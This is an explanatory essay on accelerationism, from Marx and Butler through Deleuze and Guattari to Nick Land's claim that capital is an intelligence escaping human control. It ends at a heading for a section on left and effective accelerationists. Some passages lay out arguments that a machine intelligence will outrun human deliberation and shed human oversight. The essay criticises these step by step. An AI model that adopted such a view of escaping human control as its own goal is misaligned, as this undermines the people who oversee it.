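# Accelerationism on runaway capitalism, the end of human labour and the rise of a superintelligence

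## Where accelerationism comes from and what it argues

Accelerationism is a family of theories that treat capitalism and technology as a single, self-reinforcing process. Investment pays for better machines, the machines raise profits, and the profits pay for more investment. Most accelerationists also think it futile to resist the process from outside or to retreat from it. The American critic Steven Shaviro, in *No Speed Limit* (2015), defines the position as the argument that "the only way out is the way through". Accelerationists agree on little else. Some are socialists who want to take the machines over, others are technologists who expect general prosperity, and the British philosopher Nick Land, who wrote the starkest version, expects the process to end in a machine intelligence that has no need of people.

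"Capital" ordinarily means wealth that people use to produce more wealth, such as a loom or the loan that bought it. Land uses the word for the whole self-reinforcing process of investment and technology. The claim that "capital is escaping" sounds absurd if it is about looms, but it may at least be arguable if it is about this process.

### Thermostats and runaway loops

Accelerationists borrowed much of their vocabulary from cybernetics, the science of control and communication that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warmer. Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning that every departure from the setting triggers a response that reduces it.

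The opposite happens when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes it louder, the loudspeaker sends it back into the microphone, and the hum soon grows into a howl. This is positive feedback, where "positive" means that a change produces more of the same change, not that the result is good.

Whether the hum grows into a howl depends on the factor *g* by which each trip round the loop multiplies it. After *n* trips, a hum of size *d* becomes *d* × *g*ⁿ. Ten trips make it about a thousand times louder if *g* = 2, and reduce it to about a thousandth if *g* = 0.5. Moving the microphone back a metre may be enough to turn the first case into the second. Even a howl stops growing when the amplifier runs out of power. So anyone who describes a whole civilisation as a runaway loop has to show that the loop exists, that its factor stays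 above one, and that the limit on its growth is a long way off.

The most important economic example is reinvested profit. A mill owner who earns 10% a year on £100 and puts all the profit back into the mill has about £259 at work after ten years. Competition pushes owners to reinvest, since one who spends the profit on a country house may soon face rivals with newer looms and lower prices. Land reads modern history as a loop of this kind, in which commerce and industry stimulate each other. The institutions that dampen the loop act as the thermostat. According to *A Marxist heresy?*, a review essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, the most obvious of these in Land's later writings is the state.

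### Marx and Butler on machines

The idea that machinery might reverse the relation between people and their tools is much older than cybernetics. Karl Marx set it out in the "Fragment on Machines", a few pages of the notebooks later published as the *Grundrisse*. *Marx against Marx*, a critical study of the passage, dates it to February 1858 and traces the title to an Italian translation of 1964.

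Marx writes in the *Grundrisse* that a tool transmits the worker's activity to the material, and the result depends on the worker's skill. With a machine, the skill is in the machine itself. The worker supervises it and guards against interruptions, and its movement governs what the worker does. Marx describes an automatic system of machines as an automaton with mechanical and intellectual organs, and the workers as merely its "conscious linkages". The science that makes the automaton work is not in the workers' heads, and they encounter it through the machine as an "alien power".

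Marx also explains how production gets to this point. Employers divide a craft into simpler and simpler motions until a machine can replace the workers. Later, when industry is large enough, invention itself becomes a business. Firms apply science to production because it is profitable, and the growth of production in turn advances science, a feedback loop between capital and technology that Marx described a century before anyone drew it as a diagram.

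Marx expected a very different outcome from Land. He argued that capitalism cuts the labour that goes into each product to a minimum, yet labour time remains its measure of wealth. That measure makes less sense as automation advances, until production for exchange breaks down and the workers take possession of the surplus. Automation then gives everyone free time, and people remain as "watchman and regulator" of production. Marx adds that machines would still be useful if they stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money. Left accelerationists start from that remark, while Land's readers tend to start from Marx's account of machinery as an alien power.

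Samuel Butler approached the question through Darwin in *Erewhon* (1872). The novel grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article he published under a pen name in a New Zealand newspaper. Its narrator visits a country whose people destroyed their machines centuries earlier, after a civil war, and translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded them to do it. Butler was writing satire, but the treatise contains real arguments.

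Its fictional author fears the rate at which machines are changing, not any existing machine, because no class of living things has ever developed so fast. He answers the objection that machines cannot breed by pointing out that red clover cannot breed without the bumblebee that carries its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. People might be to machines what the bee is to clover. A tougher objection is that machines exist only as long as they are useful, so their owners will always be in charge. He accepts the premise but draws the opposite conclusion, because anyone who fails to adopt the better machine falls behind a competitor who does. The people who could stop would therefore lose by stopping. He adds that people already depend on machines so heavily that humankind would die out in six weeks if it lost every machine and the knowledge to build more.

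The point about competition is the most durable part of the book because it doesn't require machines to want anything. According to the treatise, most people will accept their own demotion, since it will come gradually and bring cheaper food and clothing. Some will even look forward to it, expecting machines to treat them as well as people treat their dogs and horses. The treatise recommends destroying the machines while there is time, which makes it a strange precursor to a movement that wants to speed up their development.

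### France after 1968

The language of modern accelerationism comes from French philosophy, above all from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They argue that codes held earlier societies together. These were the customs that settled what people owed one another and what land and goods were for. In their account, capitalism dissolves these codes and replaces them with money and calculation. They call this breaking up of fixed customs, institutions and identities "deterritorialization", and they think capitalism does more of it than any earlier system.

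The standard example is the peasant who becomes a factory worker. Landowners enclose the land, the old household and guild break down, and the peasant is free to go anywhere but has nothing to sell except labour. Meanwhile, money is no longer tied to land and rank and can buy whatever is for sale. Capitalism begins when these workers and this money come together, and money, which had previously only financed trade, takes direct control of production.

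Deleuze and Guattari insist that this meeting might never have happened. Rome had private estates, great fortunes, production for the market and a mass of dispossessed people, yet it developed a slave economy. The book therefore gives little support to later writers who treat the rise of capital as inevitable. Deleuze and Guattari also pair deterritorialization, which dissolves existing order, with a "violent and artificial reterritorialization", in which states and other institutions rebuild fixed order out of whatever is available. Capitalism as they describe it has runaway feedback and stabilizing feedback at the same time.

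In the passage that made the book famous among accelerationists, Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is revolutionary. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wonder whether the revolutionary path might instead lead deeper into the movement of the market. Perhaps, they write, deterritorialization has not gone far enough, and the thing to do is "Not to withdraw from the process, but to go further". They take the phrase "accelerate the process" from Nietzsche, who was writing about the levelling of European man, not trade.

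These lines are thin support for a programme. Shaviro thinks that readers have taken them out of context. They were partly a provocation aimed at Amin, and they look less reckless given that three years later the Khmer Rouge cut Cambodia off from the world, with calamitous results. Shaviro adds that opening poor countries to the market from the 1980s onwards had calamitous results too. The wording is also cautious, with a question followed by a "perhaps".

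Another claim in the book did at least as much to separate accelerationism from orthodox Marxism. Marx expected capitalism to collapse under its contradictions. Deleuze and Guattari reply that social machines "make a habit of feeding on the contradictions they give rise to", a line that *Nowhere Fast*, a blogger's history of the movement, treats as central to the story. If crises sustain capitalism, there is no point in waiting for one to end it. Jean-François Lyotard went further in 1974, claiming that nineteenth-century factory workers had *enjoyed* the destruction of their village identities and asking his readers to spit on him for saying so.

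In *The Wandering of Humanity*, the French communist writer Jacques Camatte (1973) shared this loss of faith in contradictions but drew a much bleaker conclusion. He argues that capital has gone from ruling the factory to ruling all of society, and in doing so "has run away (as the cyberneticians put it)". He also argues that neither the working class nor the limits of nature can be relied on to stop it. He dates the escape to the era of fascism, the popular fronts and the New Deal, well before computers mattered to the economy. He gives no measurements and bases his case on his reading of Marx and of twentieth-century politics.

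Camatte sketches three futures besides the destruction of humanity, which he does not rule out. In one, people become accessories of an automated system. In another, they turn into a programmable species that is no longer *Homo sapiens*. In the third, which he calls "generalized lunacy", they chase satisfactions that always lie a little ahead. Even in the automated future people keep "an executive role", and he holds that capital still needs human activity and creativity to continue. Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian, in *#Accelerate* (2014), the anthology that gave the movement its canon, summarise his view as being that capital has become "truly independent of human will". That is fair if the stress falls on *will*. Capital as Camatte describes it resembles a traffic jam, which is independent of the will of every driver in it but would vanish if they all stopped driving. Land's argument,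 by contrast, requires capital that can continue without people.

Camatte advised people to stop measuring a society by its production and to abandon the world that capital had made. Anarchists who reject industrial civilisation altogether took a good deal from his work. A person can therefore fully accept that capital is a runaway process and still reject accelerating it.

### Warwick, the name and the branches

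These texts came together at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. The theorist Sadie Plant started the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) there, and Land became its leading figure after she left. The group mixed French philosophy with cybernetics, science fiction and jungle, a fast electronic dance music of the time. An essay in the art journal e-flux credits Land with joining Wiener's cybernetics to the philosophy of Deleuze and Guattari. The university later denied any connection with the group, which continued from a flat in nearby Leamington Spa and broke up in the early 2000s.

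As Shaviro points out, Land ignores reterritorialization, the side of capitalism that rebuilds order and blocks its own tendencies. This omission was his decisive change to the French theory he inherited, and it reduces Deleuze and Guattari's account of capitalism to a runaway loop. Land then argued that the loop leads to the technological singularity, at which the joint growth of markets and machines escapes human control.

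None of these people called themselves accelerationists at the time. The British critic Benjamin Noys, who had come across Land and the CCRU in the early 1990s while writing a thesis, named the tendency in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) and meant the name as a criticism. The word had already appeared in a 1967 science fiction novel. In *Malign Velocities* (2014), Noys tells the story of those who hope to break capitalism by taking it further, and warns readers at the outset, "I don't agree with this story." By then others had adopted the label with some pride. Bloggers had been arguing over the idea since the late 2000s, and *Nowhere Fast* presents their version as a left-wing response to the financial crash of 2008, when capitalism failed and nothing replaced it.

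Accelerationism has three main branches today. Land's, known as right or unconditional accelerationism, holds that human politics cannot or should not steer the process. Left accelerationism, which dates from a 2013 manifesto by Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, holds that capitalism now impedes technology and that automation should serve common ends. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in Silicon Valley in 2022. Its supporters want AI and markets to advance without restriction because of the benefits they expect. Some far-right terrorists use the word in a different sense, for violence meant to bring society down.

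### The argument in six steps

The claim that runaway capitalism ends in the rule of a superintelligence is a chain of claims, set out in order below.

1. Capitalism and technology reinforce each other: profit pays for better machines, and better machines bring in profit.
2. As the loop speeds up, the time available for human decisions shrinks.
3. Machines replace human labour, and after that human thinking.
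4. The system becomes too fast and too complex for people to manage.
5. Only a superintelligence can run it, that is, a system that outperforms people at practically all intellectual work, including the running of organisations and economies.
6. That intelligence does not serve people.

No step in the argument guarantees the next. Profit and invention could reinforce each other slowly enough to give parliaments plenty of time to deliberate. Machines could do all the work while their human owners still decide what the economy makes. A superintelligence could run everything and still do as people ask. Each step needs its own evidence, and the uncertainty compounds. If someone gave each step an 80 per cent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole argument would have a probability of about 26 per cent.

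Very few authors hold all six, and most of the famous names drop out early.

| Author | Steps held | Where the author turns off |
|---|---|---|
| Marx | 1 and part of 3 | People go on supervising production, and workers can take it over |
| Butler's fictional treatise | 1, 4 and parts of 3 and 6 | Many machines, with no single intelligence in charge; people survive as their domestic animals |
| Deleuze and Guattari | Part of 1 | No forecast of a machine intelligence |
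| Camatte | 1, 4 and part of 3 | Capital still depends on human activity |
| Land | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 | Capital is itself the intelligence, so nobody hands it the economy to run |
| Williams and Srnicek | Part of 1, and 3 as a goal | Capitalism holds technology back, and people can master the process |
| Effective accelerationists | 1 | The outcome is good for people, or at any rate worth having |

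Step 2 comes almost entirely from Land. Butler noticed how fast machines were changing, but the idea that this might leave no time to make decisions about them is the theme of a much later text, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017). Land writes that accelerationism predicts "you'll be too slow to deal with it coherently", where "you" means human opinion in general.

Step 5 often appears in accounts of accelerationism but is hard to find in accelerationist texts. When the journalist Andy Beckett introduced the movement to *Guardian* readers in 2017, he attributed to it the belief that people delude themselves if they think economic and technological progress can be controlled, which is step 4. *Nowhere Fast* quotes this summary, connects it with the arrival of machines that can do anything a human mind can, and raises the question of whether capitalism will then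 need us. That question leads towards step 6, but a reader who wants to reach step 6 by argument has to supply a step in between.

Step 5 fills the gap, but it assumes that somebody or something has to run the economy. Followers of the economist Friedrich Hayek would say that even the economy of 1900 needed no manager, because prices coordinated it. If they are right, an economy could pass far beyond human understanding without needing a superintelligence to run it.

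## Nick Land's case that capital is an intelligence building itself

Nick Land agrees with Hayek's followers that an economy needs no manager. They see the market as a way for people to coordinate their plans, but Land thinks it is an intelligence that is still building itself, partly out of people.

Land was born in 1962, taught philosophy at Warwick until 1998 and later moved to Shanghai. His argument is scattered over texts written between 1992 and 2018. They mix French theory, cybernetics and horror fiction, which makes it hard to tell his claims from stylistic effects. Most of the argument can be restated in ordinary economic language, which makes some of it stronger.

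### A loop that redesigns itself

Anyone who describes capitalism as a runaway loop has to explain why it will not stop, as a loudspeaker stops getting louder when the amplifier runs out of power. Land tried to explain this in *Circuitries* (1992), which Mackay and Avanessian reprint in their anthology. He quotes a standard warning that positive feedback destroys the system it occurs in unless something checks it. Land thinks this holds only for "short-range" runaway circuits, in which a quantity grows in a burst and then collapses. A "long-range" circuit changes its own design as it grows, so that its self "is perpetuated as something redesigned".

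A housing bubble is a short-range circuit. Rising prices attract buyers, the buyers push prices up further, and after the crash the houses are the same houses. The early steam engine was closer to the long-range kind. Engines pumped water out of coal mines and burned some of the coal, cheaper coal made more engines worth building, and the people who built them improved the design until engines could haul the coal away on rails. The inefficiency of the first engines would have stopped the first loop, but it didn't bind the later ones. (Land's own examples are Nietzsche's will to power, Freud's death drive and the self-organising structures studied by the chemist Ilya Prigogine, and they help less.)

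This is a good reply to the claim that every runaway must burn out. It doesn't show that capitalism will last, since a loop that has redesigned itself to get past one limit may still fail at the next, and Land offers no test for telling in advance which runaways will last. He is also inconsistent on this point. He wrote in an online essay from the mid-2000s, which Guariento (2017) quotes at length in *Introduzione al pensiero di Nick Land*, that capitalism "has no external limit", but in 2014 he conceded that only "the most radically anomalous cases" of explosive growth can last.

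*Circuitries* also extends the argument from labour to thought. Factories took work out of the village and the household and reorganised it around machines, and Land expects software to do the same to thinking. He writes that "Human brains are to thinking what mediaeval villages were to engineering". In his view, thinking began in brains, but they are too cramped for what it will become. He thought artificial intelligence might take a few decades to pass the biological kind, and that it was superstitious to expect human dominance to last for centuries. This was an eccentric forecast for a philosophy lecturer to make in 1992, but it has held up better than most forecasts of the time.

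### An invasion from the future

Land's best-known image comes from *Machinic Desire*, a 1993 essay collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011). Land describes what people take for the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to assemble itself entirely from the resources of its enemy, humanity.

Taken literally, this puts effects before causes. Land gave a more sober version twenty years later in *Teleoplexy*, the essay he wrote for Mackay and Avanessian's anthology. A share is a claim on future earnings. Its price depends on what investors expect those earnings to be, and it affects whether the company can hire people and build factories. In this way, values that exist only as probabilities gain "a power of command" over what happens now.

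The Stargate Project illustrates a sense in which an AI that nobody has built can already determine what people do on a construction site. In *The no-human future*, the Australian philosopher Vincent Lê (2026) describes the project as a joint venture between the US government and four companies, including OpenAI, that aims to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029. Builders have to start work years before the income that would repay this investment arrives.

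On this reading, people form expectations about the future and those expectations then have effects, so nothing travels backwards in time. This gives people a larger role than Land would like, because somebody has to hold the expectation and invest on the basis of it. Land might reply that trading software increasingly does both.

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit called ideas that work in this way "hyperstitions", meaning fictions that help to make themselves true. Guariento explains the word as a blend of "hype" and "superstition". A rumour that a bank is about to fail can work similarly, because depositors who believe it withdraw their money and the bank fails. A hyperstition differs from such a rumour mainly in starting out as an open invention, such as a novel or a film. William Gibson's science fiction, which Land quotes constantly, gave people the word "cyberspace" and a picture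 of it before much like it existed, and some of its readers went on to build computer networks.

Land takes the idea much more literally. The CCRU wrote about "Lemurs", entities that haunt the minds of the living, and in 2025 Land told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, that these are not metaphors but, roughly, "time-traveling AIs from the future". To support this, he described a Canadian psychology professor whose students invented a religion, performed its rituals and began to report unsettling coincidences. If the story is accurate, it shows that rituals affect the people who perform them, but it is not evidence about the future. The economic argument does not depend on this literal reading.

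Guariento sees a conflict between two of Land's claims. Land presents humanity's transformation into something machine-like as the destination of history, but he also says that stories can bring a future about. The stories are unnecessary if the destination is certain. If they do matter, the outcome depends partly on which stories people choose to tell, and they could choose different ones.

### Hosts and scaffolding

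In 2017 Land summed up the human role in capital's development: "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master". A parasite needs its host, so it is difficult to explain why the host would be only temporary. Samuel Butler compared people to the bee that carries the clover's pollen, but clover still depends on the bee, so Land needs an example in which the dependence ends.

Land drew on a theory about the origin of life. Natural selection seems to require molecules as complex as DNA, which seem too complex to have arisen without it. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that crystals in clay came first. In his account, the crystals copied their own patterns with small variations, and those that lasted became more common. Some happened to assemble pieces of organic molecules, which were better at copying, gradually took over the process and eventually no longer needed the clay. The robotics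 researcher Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that a comparable change was under way, with machines in the role of the organic molecules. In *Machinic Desire*, Land adopts both Cairns-Smith's account and Moravec's extension of it, and presents capitalism as the force driving the transition to machines.

The comparison describes a change from complete dependence to none, with no step that requires a plan and no point at which the original system could have resisted. But Cairns-Smith's theory is speculation about events that left almost no trace, and even a proven case would only show that such a takeover can happen. Land also admitted that capital was far from this kind of independence. In *CyberGothic*, from later in the 1990s, he writes that technical systems have no reproductive system of their own and therefore remain in "parasitic dependence upon human social processes". Until machines can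 mine materials and manufacture, repair and replace themselves, people remain the host, and Camatte's view that capital lives on human activity is correct.

### How people lose their hold on the loop

In *Meltdown*, a talk he gave at Warwick in May 1994, Land dates the start of runaway capitalism to the Renaissance, when rational calculation and ocean navigation joined up with trade. The result was a loop in which commerce funds industry and industry expands commerce. For example, a merchant sells cloth abroad and puts the profit into better looms. The looms make cloth cheaper, so more people can afford it, and ships, railways and telegraphs bring more distant customers within reach. The larger market pays for still better looms and faster ships.

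In Land's account, nobody has to intend the overall outcome, and the people who take part steadily lose the ability to do anything else. For workers, this happens through bookkeeping. A firm records wages as a cost and a machine as a way to reduce it, so it always has a reason to replace workers when a machine would be cheaper. Land concludes that, from the standpoint of capital, a human being is "a problem, drag". In his view, capital keeps its human features only as "a symptom of underdevelopment", much as early cars kept the shape of carriages.

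Owners do better out of the process but are hardly freer, since according to Land they gain only as long as they do what maximises profit. In *Machinic Desire* he asks what could be less personal than someone with $10 billion striving to double it. A desire for food, houses or yachts doesn't explain the second $10 billion. Land thinks "greed" is misleading because it treats a property of the system as a vice of the individual.

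Land claims that the process escaped its owners' control in the late nineteenth century, and that governments tried to regain control through fascism and social democracy, but both attempts broke down in the 1980s. Camatte had dated the escape to the period in which Land places these failed attempts.

These claims vary in strength. The claim about wages is ordinary economics and holds wherever a machine can do the job. Land overstates the pressure on owners, because rich people found museums and hospitals, and an owner without close competitors can ignore profit for years. He offers no evidence for the claim about governments beyond the narrative itself, and most of the states he thought were in irreversible crisis in 1994 still tax and regulate their economies.

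### Teleoplexy

Critics of capitalism have long complained that it turns means into ends: people first made tools in order to live, and now they live in order to keep the tools running. In *Teleoplexy*, Land calls this complaint the "Perennial Critique". He accepts it as an accurate description but does not object to what it describes. "Teleoplexy", from the Greek *telos*, "purpose", is his name for purpose that has become tangled up with itself in this way. For example, a company founded to make shoes may, fifty years later, have sold the shoe business, moved into property and software, and adopted whatever aim keeps it in business.

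Land traces the link between finance and technology to the nature of investment, drawing on the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who argued that production becomes more powerful as it becomes more roundabout. Someone who stops catching fish by hand and goes hungry for two days to weave a net will catch far more next week. Weaving the net is saving, because it gives up present consumption, and it is also technology, because it produces a better tool. Land concludes that finance and technology are two aspects of one activity, which he calls "techonomic". If he is right, no one can keep the technology and get rid of the capital, and this is his main disagreement with the left accelerationists.

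In 2017 Land made a stronger but less impressive claim against them, that anything able to sustain the acceleration of society "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This settles the dispute only by defining capital as whatever sustains acceleration. If a socialist planning office automated an economy faster than any market had, Land would have to call the planning office capital, and calling something capital would no longer help anyone know what to expect from it.

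Land wants teleoplexy to be a quantity like speed or temperature, which have degrees but do not add up as weights do. More teleoplexy should appear as higher productivity, stronger competitiveness and higher asset prices. But he lists several reasons why stock prices can't measure it directly. Prices measure things only relative to one another, they include guesses about the future, and a bubble raises them without raising anything else. Traders also change what a measure captures once they start using it. Land writes that accelerationism must eventually measure teleoplexy "or disintegrate trying". He has not published a measurement, so by his own standard the theory is still an unfinished research programme.

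### Why capital is the AI

Land thinks that capital is itself the superhuman AI that many people expect capitalism to produce, and that the AI systems in laboratories are some of its newer parts. He means this literally and has an argument for it.

Land's case starts from the claims in *Machinic Desire* that "things are exactly as they operate" and that thought is "something that matter can do". If so, anything that does what an intelligence does is intelligent, even if it has no soul, face or feeling of being somebody.

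Land calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of production, meaning that the intelligence is in the operation of the system and not in anyone who directs it. Thousands of firms try different answers to the same problem, money flows to the answers that customers prefer, and the others disappear. The resulting prices combine information that no single participant has in full. Economists since Hayek have made this point without concluding that the market is alive. If Land is right, trying to rescue the economy by removing its markets would destroy its intelligence.

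The last part of the argument is that some of the system's profit goes into making the market itself better at finding answers, through telegraphs, statistics, computerised exchanges and software that predicts demand. It is as if a brain could earn money and spend it on more neurons. On this view, the investment that pays for an AI laboratory and the AI the laboratory produces belong to one process of self-improvement, and any boundary between them would be arbitrary. In *Meltdown*, Land writes that AI "arrives itself" before it arrives in the laboratory.

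*Teleoplexy* describes the end of the process. At some point, the price system would favour whatever speeds up its own development. It would direct capital into automation, self-replication and self-improvement until an intelligence explosion followed and the price system itself became a self-improving mind. Because Land equates intelligence with this self-amplification, he rejects the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

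The argument is better than its reputation, but it uses "intelligence" in two senses. Markets are clearly intelligent in the sense that they solve problems nobody set, as evolution and ant colonies do. Biologists use the term "teleonomy" when a system behaves as if it had goals, without any conscious intention. To escape human control, an intelligence would also have to represent the world, including itself, and act on that representation to extend itself. Self-investment might turn a market into this second kind of intelligence, but Land doesn't explain how. He says only that it would need a monetary system arranged "in ways not yet determinable with confidence".

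Treating capital and AI as the same thing is therefore defensible as a way of drawing boundaries, much as a biologist may treat a whole hive as one organism. The prediction that this larger system will become self-aware is a separate claim. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article that traces Land's idea back to Kant and to Land's own early work on desire, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds his account of real tendencies in capitalism persuasive, but argues that its contradictions give good grounds to doubt that capital has become independent of human subjects.

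### Why deliberation comes too late

*A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* contains the part of Land's case that has found most sympathy outside the movement. Land argues that the loop reduces the time available for making decisions, while people who debate how to use that time assume they will always have about as much of it as before. He describes a public conversation that starts now as "just in time to be too late", because people don't begin to discuss acceleration until it is impossible to overlook, when they have the least time left.

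The argument depends on how long institutions take to decide compared with how quickly technology changes. A parliament might need six years to get from its first hearing to a law in force. If a new generation of some technology arrives every twelve years, the law takes effect halfway through a generation and governs the other half. If a generation lasts three years, the machines the law was written for are two generations old by the time it takes effect. Parliament has lost control without becoming any slower. Land adds that as technology speeds up, the growing pressure also makes institutions worse at deciding, so "events increasingly just happen".

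Land had put numbers on the compression in *Meltdown*. He lists a series of thresholds without saying what happened at any of them: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them are 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. Each gap is half the one before, and if the halving goes on, all the remaining gaps together add up to a single year:

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1

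Infinitely many thresholds would therefore fit before the end of 2012, the year when Land's process reaches infinite density, according to the editors of *Fanged Noumena*. This also best explains why he speaks of a singularity and not just of rapid growth. Something that doubles every ten years becomes enormous but is finite on every date. If the doubling time itself keeps shrinking by a fixed proportion, however, the quantity becomes infinite on a particular day.

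That day has passed. Land evidently got the dates by repeated halving and not from the historical record, so we can learn little about capitalism from the failure, but it shows how easily the pattern produces a deadline without any evidence. In 2025 he cited other people's forecasts instead, telling Sobchak that "even cautious people" were talking about artificial general intelligence in the range of 2027.

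Even with better dates, the argument from time would have a gap, because people can decide slowly in advance how to respond quickly. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically stop trading when prices fall by an amount that officials set long before the crash. Land knows about such devices, and in *Teleoplexy* he predicts that the "controlled explosion", usually under the name of regulation, will be the typical practical concern of modern civilisation. His conclusion that deliberation comes too late holds for societies that discuss each event only after it happens, but it applies to societies that plan ahead only if events are also too novel for any rule made beforehand, which he asserts more than he argues.

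### A process with no manager

Land does not hold step 5 of the argument, that a superintelligence has to take over the running of the economy. In *Circuitries* he objects to planning itself. He writes that "All planning is theopolitics", meaning that planners imitate a creator who designs the world beforehand and then issues orders to it. He regards this sort of domination as a sign that a circuit works badly. For him, control in the proper sense is "guidance into the unknown", in which a system finds its way by trying things and responding to the results.

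The same preference shaped his view of AI. In 1994 many researchers still hoped to build intelligence out of explicit rules and databases. Land instead backed "connectionist" systems, networks that learn from examples and behave in ways their builders' theories don't account for. Today's leading AI models are networks of this kind. Land wrote that "No one knows what to expect", and he saw this as a point in their favour.

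In *Teleoplexy*, Land expects the future economy to be more dispersed, with money tilting "towards depoliticization and crypto-digital distribution". He suggests that capital may spread unnoticed into households, as people buy computers and 3D printers that official statistics count as consumer goods. He does foresee large powers, such as corporations, cities, states and intelligence agencies, but he treats them as masks over the process and obstacles that bend its course. One possible obstacle is a "singleton", a single agent in control of everything, and he writes that the singularity might be *aborted* on such a path. Land's most systematic text therefore presents rule by one machine as a way the accelerationist prophecy could fail, although popular accounts describe it as the prophecy itself.

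If a government or a "friendly AI" project could abort the process, as Land concedes, then it is not inevitable, although his writing usually implies that it is.

In 2018, ten years to the day after the Bitcoin white paper was published, Land began releasing *Crypto-Current*, a book on Bitcoin and philosophy, in instalments. A digital coin is only data, so its owner could copy it and spend it twice. Traditionally, a bank prevents this by keeping the accounts. Bitcoin replaces the bank with a public ledger on many computers, which compete to add the next page and earn new coins for doing so. The currency thus pays for the machines that keep it secure. Land sees this as a closed loop, with no "trusted third party" and no indispensable part of the network.

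The book turns this into a philosophical principle. Land argues that it is an error to identify the function of a whole system with some node inside it, as if the bank *were* the money or the king *were* the state. A network without indispensable nodes is a practical refutation of that error. Land doesn't apply the principle to AI in these opening pages, but the implication is hard to avoid. If capital is the intelligence, then no particular machine, company or model can be, and anyone waiting for a superintelligence to take control is mistaking a node for the whole system.

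Other passages in Land are harder to fit with this. *Machinic Desire* forecasts "an integrated and automatized" intelligence at war with human society, which sounds like one thing with one aim. The two descriptions are compatible if capital is unified in the way a language or an ecosystem is, as one system with nothing in charge. But ecosystems do not wage war or carry out escapes. The more seriously a reader takes Land's decentralisation, the less sense it makes to speak of what capital wants. Bitcoin has a simpler weakness as a model of independence, since its coins have value only as long as people want them.

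### What slows it down, and two kinds of accelerationist

If capital is a runaway loop, political questions come down to what slows it. Land's answer has changed. In his earliest essay on the subject, from 1988, it was the nation, the family and race. According to the editors of *Fanged Noumena*, he thought trade and migration would dissolve these loyalties if capitalist states did not keep restoring them, and he looked to a militant feminism to complete the process. In that essay he paid close attention to how capitalism rebuilds fixed order, which his later work leaves out.

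By the 2010s Land thought democracy was holding capital back. e-flux describes him and the American programmer Curtis Yarvin as the two main representatives of neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy and equality. This position follows fairly directly from his cybernetics. Voters who lose their jobs or their savings ask for compensation, and governments that want their votes provide it. *Teleoplexy* lists central banking, social justice and the balance of power between states among its compensating mechanisms. A theorist who thinks compensation slows capital down will look for a form of government that doesn't have to provide it. Land admires China, and has called its mix of communism and capitalism the greatest engine of development the world has known.

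This creates a difficulty, because nobody needs to campaign against restraints on a process that cannot be stopped. Accelerationists have resolved it in two ways, which gave rise to two labels. *Right accelerationists* think that the process can be held back but should not be, so their programme is to deregulate, shrink the state, and weaken or abolish democratic control. *Unconditional accelerationists* think that no programme makes enough difference to matter, so they describe the process without recommending that anyone hurry or slow it.

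Land has taken both positions. *Machinic Desire* sets out a programme when it calls for "ever more uninhibited marketization", and his neoreactionary journalism was also programmatic. But in a 2017 essay he declared that the unconditional accelerationists were now carrying accelerationism forward, and he ended by saying that its colder variants tend to laugh when people say that something must be done. In 2025 he took a position between the two, telling Sobchak, "You can't command the process, but you can move with it."

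The unconditional position fits Land's theory of time better. The right-wing position is easier to reconcile with the passage in which states or safety projects abort the singularity, since it treats them as real obstacles. Land can't hold both positions at full strength, and which one a reader accepts matters in practice, because if the singularity can be stopped, people who want to stop it have a reason to try.

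### Land's readers since 2025

For most of his career Land had a small following among artists, bloggers and philosophers. In late 2025 *Spike Art Magazine* found him "suddenly everywhere", with long articles in *Compact*, *Tablet* and the *Financial Times*. Tucker Carlson, one of the most popular podcasters in the United States, had devoted much of a programme to him. D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* reports that Carlson's guest, the occult researcher Conrad Flynn, said people were building the demons of the Book of Revelation with AI and that this was Land's position. Land gave Sobchak a milder account, saying that the human mind is porous and that "possession" is a philosophical term for thoughts that come from outside it. In February 2026 admirers held a private party for him in San Francisco called "Nick Land Acknowledgement".

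Lê has done most to present Land as a serious philosopher. His book *Unknown Lands* appeared in 2025, but he wrote most of it in 2017 and 2018, before the present interest in AI, according to *Land Down Under* (Hurst, 2026), a report on the book's Melbourne launch. Lê argues that Land has kept a single aim despite changing sides, which is to attack the human habit of treating the universe as if it revolved around us. The young Land expected a revolution against capitalism to do this. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better, because a machine more intelligent than people would prove how limited and accidental their own intelligence is. Lê considers the result a philosophy of human extinction, and thinks that both the terrorists and the technologists who now use the word "accelerationism" have misunderstood it.

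Unlike the economic reconstruction, Lê's reading explains why Land welcomes an outcome that most people would want to prevent. It also gives a reason for caution, because a thinker who is looking for the most humiliating possible account of humanity may accept the evidence for it too easily.

In his 2026 essay *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, Tyler recommends reading Land for his diagnosis, not his metaphysics. Tyler thinks Land captures how it feels to live among systems that change faster than anyone can interpret them. But he also thinks Land treats a historical tendency as a law of being. Once capital is described as an inhuman intelligence that selects its own future, exploitation and colonial violence start to look like necessary effects of the process, with nobody responsible for them.

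Land's most influential admirer, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, lists him as a "patron saint" but disagrees with him about the main point, which is whom capital serves. In 2023 Andreessen wrote about the same "techno-capital machine" that Land had described three decades earlier, and declared that it "serves us".

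## Left-wing and effective accelerationists: faster technology for human ends

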